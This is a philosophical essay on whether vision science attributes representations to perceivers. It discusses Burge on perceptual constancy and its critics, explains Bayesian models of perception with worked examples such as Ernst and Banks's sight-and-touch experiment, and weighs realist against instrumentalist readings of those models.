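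The same reasoning applies to the thermostat next to the lamp. If the angle of the eyes underdetermines the position of the disc, then the state of the strip also underdetermines the temperature of the room. Burge can keep convergence as an example of perception only by making underdetermination so common that it no longer helps to separate perception from information registration.

### The fruit fly's problem

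There also seem to be constancies without constraints. Fruit flies turn in the direction their surroundings move. If the scene moves left, the fly turns left, which shifts the image to the right. A fly that treated this shift as a movement of the world would turn right, then left again, and so on.

The fly could avoid the problem by using signals about its own movements, as Ganson and colleagues suggest. If it turns 5 degrees to the left and the image shifts 5 degrees to the right, the two cancel out, which indicates that the world has not moved. Human vision deals with a similar problem whenever the eyes move, and psychologists call the result *direction constancy*. But cancelling out a known movement requires no assumption about what the world is usually like.

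Burge responds that cases like this involve computation without representation and are not genuine perceptual constancies. Ganson and colleagues consider this ad hoc. Burge's definition does entitle him to withhold the word "constancy" where nothing is represented, but he needs an independent reason to think that nothing is represented in the fly's case. The obvious reason is that scientists can explain the fly's turning without citing accuracy. That may be a good reason, but it makes the role of accuracy in explanations the real test, and constancy only a sign that often accompanies it.

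All these cases count against constancy as the marker of representation. Someone could accept them and still hold that vision science explains seeing by positing states that are accurate or inaccurate, even if having such states doesn't coincide exactly with having constancies.

### Is there a line between perception and sensation?

Olin (2016), in *Burge on Perception and Sensation*, argues more broadly that Burge has not secured the distinction between perception and mere sensation. One reason for doubt is that the stimulus may be richer than Burge's first step suggests. Some patterns in it, such as the 3 to 1 ratio between the paper and the card, stay the same while the lighting or viewpoint changes. Olin cites Foster and Nascimento, who showed that the ratios between the responses of cone cells in the retina could in principle support colour constancy, at least for relations between colours.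 An animal that responded to such a ratio would behave the same way in bright and dim light, and a psychologist could explain this by describing the stimulus.

This kind of explanation has limits. The ratio shows that the paper is lighter than the card but not whether it is white or grey, which is why Gilchrist needed his anchoring rule. A shadow that falls only on the paper also changes the ratio, although neither surface has changed. So Olin's objection is strong against constancies that depend on a stable pattern, but weaker against those that need something more. How many there are of each is an empirical question, and the answer could mean that Burge's argument applies to far fewer cases than he claims.

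Burge also faces a problem with smell and taste, which he excludes from perception mostly because he thinks they lack constancies. According to Coliva, his reasons are that the chemical mixtures reaching the nose are amorphous and that those we taste are already in the mouth. But in 2009 Asahina and colleagues, whom Olin cites, described a circuit that helps fruit flies perceive an odour as the same at different concentrations. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the related objection that Burge's arguments centre too much on vision.

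Burge leaves room for such findings. In the lecture that Barcellos translated, he says that if smell turns out to have constancies, it is partly perceptual, and he prefers to classify particular capacities rather than whole senses. The saltiness of food seems to involve no constancy, for example, but locating a taste on the tongue does. This makes his position easier to defend, but it also requires deciding whether each stable response is a perceptual constancy or mere selectivity, and he has given no general rule for that.

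### Whether content does any work

Ganson and colleagues also object to step 4 itself, using an idea from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Suppose an opera singer in a café sings "coffee, please", a glass shatters, and a waiter brings coffee. The sound of the words explains why the glass shattered, and their meaning explains why the waiter brought coffee. Dretske asks whether an animal's sensory states have their effects in the way the sound does or in the way the meaning does.

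His answer depends on whether the organism can learn. The bacterium *E. coli* swims towards suitable temperatures because heat changes the shape of its receptors. If the receptors came to indicate something else, the bacterium would keep swimming the same way, so what they indicate does not explain its behaviour. But a rat that has learned to follow white walls to food would stop following them if they no longer led to food.

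Many instinctive responses involve constancies. Frogs, for instance, snap at small moving things, and research that Adams and Maher discuss found that this response depends mostly on the thing's real size, not the size of its image. Suppose a frog's response is completely fixed, so that it would keep snapping even if everything small and moving became poisonous. By Dretske's test, the meaning of its visual state would be as idle as that of the bacterium's receptors, even though the frog has size constancy. This objection is more serious than the ones about flies and convergence, because it would block the inference from the science to representation wherever we drew the line.

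Burge thinks Dretske starts too late, since the best theories of learning already assume that the rat represents things. He can also question whether behaviour is the right thing to explain. In the interview with Muñoz-Suárez, he says the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done". On this view, vision scientists ask how the frog's visual system arrives at a state that fits the size of the frog's prey, and they could ask the same about a frog that never snapped at anything.

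Ganson and colleagues grant that constraints help to explain how an animal can pick things out from an ambiguous stimulus, but they deny that the meaning of the resulting state adds anything to the explanation. Suppose that something disturbs a frog's estimate of distance, so that it treats a large, distant object as if it were near. The frog will snap at something too big to eat, and its snap will fall short. One error about distance explains both failures. A critic could reply that the frog is in the state that an object 10 cm away normally causes, and that this state sets both the choice of target and the length of the snap. It is unclear whether this reply does away with accuracy or only describes it in other words, but it is at least a serious attempt at the rival explanation that Burge says nobody has provided.

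Adams and Maher object to the same step on different grounds. Mammals shiver when their core temperature drops, and shivering has the function of indicating the drop. It can also occur without a drop, so it can misindicate. They think Burge excludes shivering from representation because it concerns the animal's own body, whereas constancies concern things further away. They reply that an image on the retina is just as real as the disc that caused it, so a system that tells them apart is not distinguishing appearance from reality. This is a good criticism of Burge's talk of "objectification", his name for separating what belongs to the environment from what is peculiar to the perceiver. However, distance cannot be quite what he has in mind, since he counts the felt location of a pain as perceptual.

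Adams and Maher also argue that a system is answerable to a norm of accuracy in its own right only if it can change its behaviour in response to its errors. A window that ought to be shut fails the equivalent condition, because it cannot shut itself. Constancy mechanisms regularly make errors and cannot correct them. For example, if a 2.1 cm disc moves from 60 cm to 120 cm away, a viewer might see it as 1.9 cm wide because the shrinking image has some influence on the estimate, an error psychologists call *under-constancy*. Adams and Maher think that vervet monkeys may meet the condition, since there is some evidence that adults punish infants for false alarm calls.

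This requirement seems too strong, because an estimate can be wrong even if nothing can correct it. Psychologists also measure under-constancy by comparing the size a viewer sees with the object's real size. This comparison seems to rely on accuracy, which makes under-constancy awkward evidence for Adams and Maher's case for doing without it.

Constancies may be more useful for determining what a state represents. Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, uses them to explain why perceptions represent things in the outside world, such as the disc, rather than the stimulation those things cause. His explanation is part of a naturalistic theory of content, a project that Burge considers unnecessary. If an animal's states do represent something, a response that tracks the disc despite changes in its image is good evidence that they represent the disc, but it is weaker evidence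 that they represent anything at all.

### The perceiver or part of the perceiver

Even if Burge is right that vision scientists posit states that are accurate or inaccurate, these might be states of the visual system and not of the person. According to Ganson and colleagues, the philosopher John McDowell takes this view. He thinks that representations in a subsystem may enable someone to see a disc, but that the seeing is not itself one of those representations. Similarly, a camera's autofocus has to settle on a distance before anyone can take a sharp picture, but the setting belongs to the camera and not to the photographer.

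Burge answers by pointing to psychologists' own methods. Psychologists present their theories as accounts of how animals and people perceive, not only of what makes perception possible. They also test these theories by asking people what they see. If a viewer says that the disc looks smaller than a coin, an experimenter treats this as evidence about the state the theory posits. Burge thinks this practice makes sense only if the state is the viewer's own perception.

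The argument from reports is not decisive, since a report can be evidence about a state just because the state helped to cause it. For example, doctors treat a report of chest pain as evidence that an artery has narrowed, although the narrowing is not the pain.

Burge's own view of blindsight makes it harder still to rely on reports. People with this condition have brain damage and say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when asked to guess the orientation of a line there, they do much better than chance. As *Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness* explains, Burge holds that their perceptions represent the world just as conscious ones do. If so, a state can count as someone's perception even when they sincerely deny seeing anything, and a state must likewise be able to count as a bee's perception even though bees report nothing. Burge's better reply is therefore his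 appeal to what psychologists take themselves to be explaining. It has some force, since they usually describe the bee, rather than a system inside it, as seeing a flower and flying to it.

Even if McDowell is right, the science of vision can keep accuracy conditions. A subsystem's estimate can still be wrong about the disc, and a psychologist can still cite that error to explain what the viewer does. McDowell and Burge disagree about whether to describe seeing itself as accurate or inaccurate, or only the processing that makes seeing possible.

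## What do Bayesian models of perception attribute to the visual system?

A 2.1 cm disc 60 cm away and a 4.2 cm disc 120 cm away produce the same image, so a visual system that arrives at one size must favour some scenes over others. Marr's theory explains this with constraints, and Burge's with formation principles. Bayesian models use probabilities, which come in degrees and change with the evidence. Rescorla thinks the success of these models gives the idea of mental representation more empirical support than it has ever had.

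### From a signal to probabilities

Let s be a distal property, such as the width of a disc, and let x be the signal that reaches the visual system. Bayes' theorem relates them:

p(s|x) = p(s)·p(x|s) / p(x)

The *prior*, p(s), is the probability of a given width before the signal arrives. The *likelihood*, p(x|s), is the probability of the signal if the disc has that width. The *posterior*, p(s|x), is the probability of that width after the signal arrives. Dividing by p(x), the overall probability of the signal, makes the posteriors add up to 1. Since width varies continuously, modellers usually work with a curve called a probability density, and the area under it between two widths is the probability that the true width lies between them.

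Suppose that only the two discs are possible, with priors of 0.7 for the small near disc and 0.3 for the large far one. The image is equally probable either way, so it leaves these figures unchanged. Suppose also that a noisy signal about the angle of the eyes has a probability of 0.1 if the disc is near and 0.4 if it is far. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.07 and 0.12. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.19, gives posteriors of about 0.37 for the small disc and 0.63 for the large one.

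An assumption about the environment can also take the form of a prior. A round patch that is light at the top and dark at the bottom could be a bump lit from above or a hollow lit from below, but people see a bump. Psychologists have long said that the visual system "assumes" overhead light. In the Bayesian account Rescorla describes, a prior assigns a higher probability to overhead light, which raises the posterior probability of a bump.

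### From probabilities to one estimate

The viewer sees a disc of one size and not a spread of probabilities, so a model also needs a rule for choosing an estimate. A *loss function*, L(a, s), gives the cost of estimating a when the true value is s. The expected loss of an estimate is its average cost, with each possible value of s weighted by its posterior:

expected loss of a = Σ L(a, s)·p(s|x)

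Σ sums over all possible values of s. The model's estimate is the one with the lowest expected loss. If all errors carry the same loss regardless of size, the best estimate is the most probable value, which is 4.2 cm in the example. If the loss is the square of the error, the best estimate is the average of 2.1 and 4.2 weighted by their posteriors, or about 3.4 cm. That estimate is certain to be wrong, since neither disc is 3.4 cm wide, but it avoids large errors. So the estimate that minimises expected loss may not be the one most likely to be accurate.

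In some models, as Rescorla notes, the system instead picks an estimate at random, with each estimate's chance of being picked equal to its posterior probability. It would then see the small disc about 37% of the time.

### Combining sight and touch

Suppose someone looks at a ridge while holding it between finger and thumb. Sight gives a height of 55 mm with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and touch gives 51 mm with a standard deviation of 2 mm. The standard deviation measures how much estimates scatter when the person judges the same ridge repeatedly, and its square is the variance. Assume also that the noise in each sense follows a bell curve, that the noise in one is independent of the noise in the other, and that the prior favours no height over another.

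Each estimate then gets a weight in proportion to 1 divided by its variance. The variances are 1 and 4, so the weights are in the ratio 1 to 0.25, or 0.8 for sight and 0.2 for touch. The combined estimate is

0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 51 = 54.2 mm

The variance of the combined estimate is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, so its standard deviation is about 0.89 mm. It therefore varies less than an estimate from sight alone, even though touch is less reliable than sight. Ernst (2006) adds that when one source is missing or degraded, the other can be used instead.

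A prior that favours some heights acts like a third source. If it has a mean of 50 mm and a standard deviation of 2 mm, the estimate falls to 53.5 mm. Rescorla uses the same idea to explain central tendency bias, the shift of people's estimates towards the average of what they have been shown.

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested the weighting rule in an experiment published in 2002. Four people, who did not know its purpose, judged the height of a virtual ridge, which averaged 55 mm. They saw the ridge through stereo glasses as a three-dimensional pattern of dots, and felt it through devices that pushed back against the thumb and index finger. To make sight less reliable, Ernst and Banks moved the dots randomly in depth. The range of these movements was 0, 67, 133 or 200% of the 3 cm step between the ridge and its background.

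They first measured each sense separately by asking people which of two ridges was taller. The *threshold* is the difference in height at which people chose correctly 84% of the time, and it is proportional to the standard deviation of the underlying estimate. The threshold for touch was about 8.5% of the ridge's height. The threshold for sight rose from 4% without noise to 20% with the most noise. The rule therefore predicts that the weight for sight falls from about 0.8 without noise to about 0.15 with the most noise.

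People then compared two ridges using both senses at once. One ridge's seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm, though nobody noticed. The other ridge had the same height by sight and touch, and this height varied from trial to trial. Suppose someone sees a height of 58 mm, feels one of 52 mm, and judges the ridge to be as tall as an ordinary 57 mm ridge. The match is five-sixths of the way from the felt height to the seen height, so sight has a weight of about 0.83.

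The measured weights were close to the predictions. As the noise increased, people's matches moved from the seen height towards the felt one. Their thresholds with both senses were also close to the predicted values, which were lower than for either sense alone. The participants got no feedback, and the noise changed unpredictably between trials, so their weights must have adjusted within the one second that each ridge was present. The agreement is impressive, but it comes from four people and small conflicts between the seen and felt heights. Ernst and Banks expected that the nervous system might ignore one of the senses if the two disagreed more.

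Averaging 55 and 51 makes sense only if both are estimates of the height of the same ridge. If the signals come from different things, there is good reason to ignore one of them. Gepshtein, Burge (the vision scientist Johannes Burge) and colleagues (2005) found that the combination of seen and felt signals depends on how far apart they are in space.

### Where the world enters the model

The hypotheses in this model are about the height of a ridge, not about the proximal signal, which is the pattern on the retina or the pressure on the skin. The likelihood links possible heights to signals. For vision, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it typically reflects physical laws, such as those that govern how light travels from an object to the eye. The estimate is also a height, and the loss depends on how far it is from the ridge's real height.

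Rescorla therefore finds representation both in the phenomena Bayesian psychologists explain, such as illusions, and in the mental states that explain them. For example, when light comes from below, the visual system's prior favoring overhead light leads it to estimate shape incorrectly. Rescorla calls this prior a *credal state*, a mental state that assigns probabilities to hypotheses, and he thinks we can identify it only by saying what the hypotheses are about.

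A credal state is not accurate or inaccurate in the way an estimate is. If the disc is 4.2 cm wide, an estimate of 2.1 cm is wrong, but it isn't clear that a probability of 0.37 for 2.1 cm is wrong at all. Rescorla claims that credal states have properties that can *contribute* to accuracy conditions. The hypothesis that the disc is 2.1 cm wide is true or false, and if the system settled on it, it would determine when the estimate is accurate. So a Bayesian model attributes to the visual system both an estimate with an accuracy condition and probabilities over hypotheses that have conditions of their own.

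The half of Rescorla's argument about what psychologists explain is less convincing for Ernst and Banks's experiment than for illusions. Ernst and Banks measured which ridge people called taller, and anyone can describe those choices without calling a perception accurate or inaccurate. If sight added a constant 2 mm to every height, the choices would not change, because the error would affect both ridges equally. In this experiment, "statistically optimal" means that the estimates vary as little as possible, not that they are correct.

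The half about what does the explaining is more convincing. A difference between two retinal images and a gap between finger and thumb share no physical scale on which they could be averaged. The model can combine them because it treats both as evidence about height. The brain could instead put the two on a common scale by learning which visual signals usually accompany which signals from the hand, but a critic who offers this explanation would still have to predict the weights and thresholds without treating either signal as an estimate of height. Rescorla also argues that the model's numbers cannot replace the heights, because the choice of measurement units is arbitrary.

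### What the probabilities attach to

In probability theory, probabilities attach to sets of outcomes, but the mathematics leaves open what an outcome is. Rescorla considers three candidates. Take the hypothesis that the ridge is between 54 and 55 mm high:

| Outcomes are | The hypothesis is |
|---|---|
| Possible worlds, or complete ways things might have been | The set of worlds in which the ridge is between 54 and 55 mm high |
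| Physical magnitudes | The set of heights between 54 and 55 mm |
| Mental representations | The set of mental items that attribute a height between 54 and 55 mm |

The set can contain the worlds in which the hypothesis is true, the magnitudes consistent with its truth, or the mental representations according to which it is true. He prefers mental representations but does not defend the choice, and he thinks that any of the three would make credal states representational.

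This choice affects how much the model attributes to the visual system. A set of heights does not specify which ridge has them, so something else would have to connect the set to the ridge in the person's hand. Possible worlds include the ridge, but they cannot distinguish two ways of perceiving the same fact, such as seeing a tile as square from above and from across the room. Burge's account of the constancies depends on that distinction. Mental representations can capture it, but using them requires explaining what makes a mental item stand for a height of 54 mm.

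### The best possible performance and the actual process

Researchers can use the same equations in two kinds of model. An *ideal-observer model* specifies how well anyone could do a task with the available signals. A *process model* describes the states and steps through which a perceiver actually does it. *The Bayesian boom* describes how an ideal-observer model can help researchers build a process model. They compare people's performance with the ideal, add human limitations to the model, and repeat until its performance is close to people's.

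The brain's read-out of sensory activity can be much less accurate than the best possible one. *A New Perceptual Bias Reveals Suboptimal Population Decoding of Sensory Responses* models how the brain reads out activity in the first visual area of the cortex when people discriminate finer from coarser patterns in visual noise. The model fitted to people's answers is correct 84% of the time. The best possible read-out of the same activity is correct 95% of the time and lacks a bias found in the fitted model.

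The model's description of that activity also comes from fitting people's answers, but given the activity, the 95% measures how well anyone could use it, not how people do use it. An ideal-observer model refers to the world, since an answer counts as correct only if it matches the pattern that is really there, but this describes the task and not anyone's mind. A process model attributes states to the perceiver (or, if McDowell is right, to the perceiver's visual system) because it holds that a prior and a signal cause a posterior, which in turn causes an estimate. Rescorla's argument therefore needs process models, and whether the states they posit are real is a further question.

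A process model also has to allow for a perceiver with mistaken assumptions. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) contrasts the uncertainty of an ideal observer, who knows how the world produces signals, with that of an actual observer, who may leave out variables or simplify the probabilities. An actual observer can therefore reason well from their own assumptions and still do worse than the ideal.

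People in Ernst and Banks's experiment came close to the ideal, but their performance does not show how they did it. Ernst and Banks suggested a mechanism that never calculates a variance or a weight. It has one group of neurons for sight and another for touch, and each neuron responds most to its own preferred height. The noisier the signal, the broader the peak of activity in its group. If the brain multiplies the two patterns of activity height by height, the result peaks closer to the sharper of the two, much as the weighting rule requires.

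Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, argue that good performance cannot show whether a brain represents probabilities, because any computation counts as probabilistic inference under some set of assumptions. They think requiring the assumptions to be optimal does not help, since a statistician's model is still probabilistic when its assumptions are false. They propose instead to test whether a brain state encodes uncertainty in the same way whatever the cause, such as fog, darkness or a brief glimpse, and whether it helps the brain learn new tasks in which uncertainty matters. Ernst and Banks varied one source of uncertainty in one task, so their experiment does not meet this standard.

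The claim that people represent uncertainty in some form is much less controversial. Lippl and colleagues cite experiments in which people and animals either judge which way a set of dots is moving or take a smaller but certain reward. They tend to take the certain reward when they are unsure, for instance after a very brief display. A rough signal of doubt could be enough to produce this behaviour. *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) accordingly asks how complex perceptual representations are, rather than whether they are probabilistic. For a display of many colours, it compares three models, which represent the whole distribution, the two most dominant colours, or only the most dominant one.

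Even the simplest of these models includes a state that can be inaccurate, since the colour it represents may not be the dominant one. If the visual system assigns no probabilities, Rescorla would have to give up the claim that it has credal states, but its estimate would still have an accuracy condition.

### Whether the processing is inference

Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference, and Rescorla adopts the idea in its Bayesian form. On his view, the perceptual system makes the inference, not the perceiver, who cannot become aware of it. Ludwig and Munroe oppose positing such inferences, according to *Inference and Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. But Kiefer (2017), in *Literal Perceptual Inference*, argues that they are inferences in the full, ordinary sense.

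Burge is reluctant to call the transformations within the visual system "inference". In *Reply to Block* (2014), he distinguishes them from propositional inference, which needs states with the structure of a whole sentence, such as "that ridge is tall". He thinks a perception is structured more like the phrase "that tall ridge", which picks something out and characterises it without making a statement about it.

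Burge can still agree with Rescorla about accuracy conditions, since a perception with the structure of "that tall ridge" can be wrong about the ridge. They may disagree more about the prior. Burge denies that the visual system applies its formation principles as rules, so he can say that it treats shading as if light came from above without having any state that is about light. On Rescorla's reading, the system must represent directions of light, because a prior that makes overhead light more probable assigns probabilities to those directions.

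## Are Bayesian models descriptions of the mind or only tools for prediction?

If the visual system has a prior that favours overhead light, some state inside the perceiver assigns a higher probability to light from above than to light from below. *Realists* about a successful Bayesian model think its success is good reason to believe such states exist, at least roughly as the model describes them. On their view, a prior and a signal really do cause a posterior, which then causes an estimate. *Instrumentalists* accept only that the model gives the right outputs for given inputs. They say that people perceive *as if* they had priors and posteriors.

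Rescorla needs realism about Bayesian models for his argument about representation, because a state that exists only in a psychologist's equations cannot be right or wrong about a disc. A moderate form of realism is enough, and he does not claim that the brain follows Bayes' rule exactly or stores probabilities in any particular way. One can also be a realist about a model's estimates but not about the probabilities behind them.

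### What a good fit shows

In *Bayes in the Brain*, Colombo and Seriès (2012) make the instrumentalist case that Bayesian models are, for now, tools for predicting and organising data. Their example is Ernst and Banks's experiment on ridges that people saw and felt. Ernst and Banks based their model on general considerations about combining information, not on data about the mechanisms of sight or touch. The model predicts how much people's judgements vary, but there are many ways to get from noisy signals to an estimate, and some, such as regression and look-up tables, involve no probabilities. Colombo and Seriès would reconsider if Bayesian models also made secure and informative predictions about neural mechanisms.

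Critics complain that nobody knows where priors come from, and Rescorla replies that Darwin explained a great deal without knowing how heredity works. Williams and Drayson go further in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, arguing that a model can leave out mechanisms entirely and still explain something. For example, biologists explain the life cycles of some cicadas by showing that a prime number of years minimizes overlap with other animals' cycles. So a psychologist who ignores mechanisms need not be an instrumentalist. But this does not help Rescorla much, because he needs the states between inputs and outputs, and we might learn nothing about those from a true account of the inputs and outputs.

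Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, recommend staying agnostic. They list several other frameworks for reasoning under uncertainty, including one that uses imprecise probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.5 instead of a single figure. They argue that the Bayesian framework is no simpler or more unifying than these, and that it is contentious whether the evidence favours it. Psychologists may prefer the Bayesian framework partly because statistics and machine learning supply so many ready-made tools. Their argument is a reason to doubt precise credal states, but much less of a reason to doubt accuracy conditions, since a range of probabilities for a disc's width is as much about the disc as a single probability is.

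### Plants that seem to gamble

The philosopher Ned Block thinks that even people who are realists about science in general should be instrumentalists about Bayesian models of perception. His example is a 2016 experiment reported in *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity*. Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh split each plant's roots between two pots that supplied the same amount of nutrients on average, with a constant supply in one and a variable supply in the other. According to the University of Oxford, the plants grew more roots in the variable pot when the average concentration was below 0.01 grams per litre, and more in the constant pot when it was 0.15 or higher. A sensible gambler would do the same, because the variable supply offers the only chance of getting enough when the average is too low to live on, but is a needless risk when the average is ample.

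Pea plants have no nervous system, so Block is confident that they do not represent averages or uncertainty. Evolution must have produced their behaviour in some other way, and he thinks the same may be true of our perceptual systems.

The other way could be very simple. Suppose that roots grow 0, 1 or 4 cm when the supply is 0, 1 or 2 units. A pot that alternates between 0 and 2 units then produces 2 cm of growth on average, but a constant supply of 1 unit produces only 1 cm. Suppose also that growth levels off when nutrients are plentiful, so that 8, 9 and 10 units produce 10, 13 and 14 cm. A pot that alternates between 8 and 10 units then averages 12 cm, but a constant supply of 9 units produces 13 cm. The plant therefore grows more roots in the variable pot when nutrients are scarce and in the constant pot when they are plentiful, although nothing in it keeps track of variability. Non-linear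 effects of nitrogen like these may explain some of what the real plants did.

Rescorla agrees that pea plants have no credal states, but he thinks the comparison with perception fails. Root growth is sensitive to objective probabilities in the pots, but an engineer could also build a machine that responds to how often a coin lands heads without assigning probabilities to anything. Nobody has proposed a prior or a likelihood for the pea plant, let alone used one to predict something new. By contrast, one Bayesian model of navigation assumes a prior that favours slow speeds. The model explains why people who steer towards a target using only signs of their own movement underestimate how far they have gone and so tend to overshoot. It also explains why they overshoot more when those signs are poor, and why they stop short of distant targets.

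Rescorla also grants that a system can simulate inference without performing it, but again he asks for an actual rival model. Block's example confirms that good performance alone proves little, but it is a weaker objection to a model that predicts several different results from one prior.

### Priors as biases

In *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception* (2015), Orlandi accepts that a successful Bayesian model describes something real, but questions what it describes. It may be a *bias*, a feature that inclines a system towards certain transitions without representing anything. For example, neurons that respond to patches with a light top might have strong connections to neurons whose activity leads to seeing a bump. Because light usually comes from above, a system wired this way will usually be right, even if none of its states represents light. Orlandi notes that researchers have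 fitted Bayesian models to cells in the retinas of salamanders and rabbits, which can behave as if they were testing hypotheses without doing so.

Orlandi thinks priors look more like biases than beliefs. They only make one outcome more likely than another, and do not serve as premises in an argument. We cannot use them outside perception, and evidence does little to change them, since many illusions persist after people learn that they are illusions.

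Orlandi also doubts that priors explain how we see one thing when the image has countless possible causes. Bayesian accounts of the shaded patch usually compare only two hypotheses, a bump and a hollow. Orlandi argues that the stimulus itself must exclude all the others, and that if it can do this, it might also settle which of the two we see. The last step is doubtful, because the stimulus favours a bump only for a visual system already attuned to overhead light, and psychologists introduced the prior to describe that attunement.

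Even if Orlandi is right about priors, perceptual states still have accuracy conditions, because Orlandi accepts that the state of seeing a bump can misrepresent. Rescorla would have to give up only his further claim that the system has credal states about the direction of light.

### Changing the prior

Rescorla's main reply to instrumentalists is the *argument from altered priors*. People's responses to a stimulus can change quickly when their surroundings change. A realist can explain why the responses change in a particular direction: the prior comes to match the new surroundings, and the estimates change with it. An instrumentalist can record the change but has no particular reason to expect it. Block answers that whatever simulates a prior might also simulate a change of prior. Rescorla replies that Block promises an explanation without giving one.

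One of his examples comes from *Experience can change the "light-from-above" prior* (Adams, Graf and Ernst, 2004), and *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* (Colombo, 2017) describes it in more detail. Adults judged whether shaded patches were bumps or dents, at first as if the light were roughly overhead. During training, they saw patches that appeared to be lit from the side, and after judging each one they learned its shape by touch. When they judged the original patches again, the direction of light they assumed had moved towards the side. The change also affected a different task, in which they said which side of an object was lighter.

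Feedback from touch might have taught people which kinds of shading go with which shapes, rather than changing their prior about light. But this makes the effect on lightness harder to explain, because the training was about shape, whereas a single prior about light would explain both effects. *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception* (2021), however, found that people assumed different light directions in the two kinds of task. For shape, the direction was to the left of overhead, and for lightness it was almost directly overhead. If both tasks used the same prior, a person's direction in one should predict their direction in the other, but it did not. In experiments with other three-dimensional shapes, *Visual Effects of Haptic Feedback Are Large but Local* (2011) found that the effects of touch were temporary, which suggests that people had not changed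 their underlying assumptions.

In an experiment published in 2011, Petzschner and Stefan Glasauer gave participants feedback on only the first 20 of the 200 trials in each session. On each trial, the fourteen participants used a joystick to move through a virtual stone desert until the program stopped them. They then tried to travel the same distance again and pressed a button when they thought they had. Their speed changed at random between the two parts, so timing the journey did not help. The distances ranged from 1 to 10 metres in one session, 5 to 14 in another, and 10 to 19 in a third.

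In every session, people overshot the short distances and undershot the long ones. They therefore reproduced the same distance as longer if the other distances in the session were long. For 11 of the 14, the effect was significant individually. Petzschner and Glasauer proposed a prior centred on the average distance in the session, which combines with the measured distance on a logarithmic scale. Apart from a small correction, this gives

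reproduced distance = (prior distance)^w × (measured distance)^(1−w)

where w is the weight of the prior, about 0.40 for the group. For a distance of 7 metres, the formula gives about 6.4 metres in the session that averaged 5.5 metres, and about 7.9 metres in the session that averaged 9.5.

Rescorla argues that learning from reward cannot explain this, since there was no reward. However, the model itself gives instrumentalists a better explanation. In the version that Petzschner and Glasauer prefer, the prior moves part of the way towards each new measurement, and within a few trials it is moving by a constant fraction of the gap. From then on, the model keeps a running average of recent distances and pulls each new estimate towards it by a fixed proportion. Nothing in that calculation has to stand for a probability. Petzschner and Glasauer also chose the weight to fit people's answers, whereas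 Ernst and Banks predicted their weights from separate measurements of each sense.

So the experiment is weak evidence for credal states, but a running average of distances still seems to be about distance. (Burge denies this of an ant's running total, but not of path integration that draws on perception, as these people's did.)

*Individual beliefs about temporal continuity explain variation of perceptual biases* (2022) reanalysed the data and found that neither a fixed prior nor the updated one adequately captures how much each answer depended on the previous trial. People's answers can also shift without a change in what they perceive. *A linear perception-action mapping accounts for response range-dependent biases in heading estimation* (2025) tested how people judge the direction in which they are moving, keeping the stimuli the same and changing only the range of possible responses.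 People's answers spread out as the range grew, and the study attributes most of the bias to how they turned a perception into a response. It is unclear whether this applies to people who retrace a distance instead of marking it on a scale.

Reaching experiments offer a better test, and *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* (2017) explains the logic. A display shifts the apparent position of someone's hand sideways by an amount that varies from one reach to the next. The person gets feedback only when the view of the hand is sharp. If they have only learned which correction goes with which view, they will correct in the same way when the view is blurred. If they have learned how often each shift occurs, they will rely more on that knowledge as the view gets worse. Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert found in *Bayesian Integration in Sensorimotor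 Learning* (2004) that people do rely on it more. This supports realism better than the stone desert experiment does, because people combined their knowledge of the shifts with blurred views on which they had received no feedback.

### Perceivers who fall short

Instrumentalists can also point to evidence that people perceive less well than a Bayesian ideal. Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed this evidence in *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making* (2018). People trade speed against accuracy badly, misjudge how confident they should be, and sometimes give one source of information too much weight. Rahnev and Denison advised researchers to stop asking whether perception is optimal and to build detailed models of how people perform many different tasks. That advice suits a realist, since a detailed model of a perceiver's limitations comes closer to describing the perceiver than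 a model of the ideal does.

Rescorla replies that the mind may only approximate Bayesian inference, and that some processes may not be Bayesian. He illustrates approximation with *anchoring*, people's tendency to make estimates too close to a number they have just been given, even a random one. In one model, the mind starts from that number and draws a series of samples that gradually move towards a better estimate. If it stops early, the estimate stays near the starting point. The model therefore predicts more anchoring when people are hurried or distracted, which is what happens. Williams and Drayson add that physicists use frictionless planes without giving up realism, so an idealised model of a reasoner can also be approximately true.

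These replies make realism harder to refute, but they also weaken the evidence for it. A modeller who can freely choose the prior, the loss function and the kind of approximation can fit almost any behaviour, so a good fit provides little support for realism unless separate measurements fix some of these choices in advance.

### Networks that learn to act like Bayesian observers

In *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback* (2017), Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma showed that a system can learn to behave like a Bayesian observer without anyone designing it to. They trained simple artificial networks by reducing the error in their answers, without giving them probabilities to learn from. The networks came close to optimal Bayesian performance in nine standard perceptual tasks.

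Block could cite this as a working example of simulation, but a realist could cite it too, because Orhan and Ma also found that activity inside the trained networks encoded uncertainty. On the realist's reading, error correction produced a system that performs inference.

Either way, the result makes Rescorla's appeal to missing feedback less convincing. By training on many different ranges of distances, a network with a memory could learn to shift its answers towards recent distances. It could still do this after its weights were fixed, with no further feedback. Evolution or childhood could have given the people in the stone desert the same tendency. To show that a system has a prior, a researcher would therefore need to find a part of its internal organisation that functions as a prior and can change while the treatment of new signals stays the same.

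The brain cannot store a probability density as a list of probabilities, because a density covers infinitely many ranges of values. Neurons would have to encode it indirectly, and Rescorla describes two main proposals for how they might. In *parametric* coding, neural activity fixes a few numbers that define the whole curve. Suppose three neurons respond most to heights of 50, 55 and 60 mm, and they fire 2, 6 and 2 times. The mean of the encoded curve is the average of the three heights weighted by the number of spikes, which is 55 mm. If the variance is inversely proportional to the total number of spikes, firing 1, 3 and 1 times would encode the same mean with twice the variance. In *sampling*, a quantity such as a neuron's voltage fluctuates, and the brain treats the values that occur more often as more probable.

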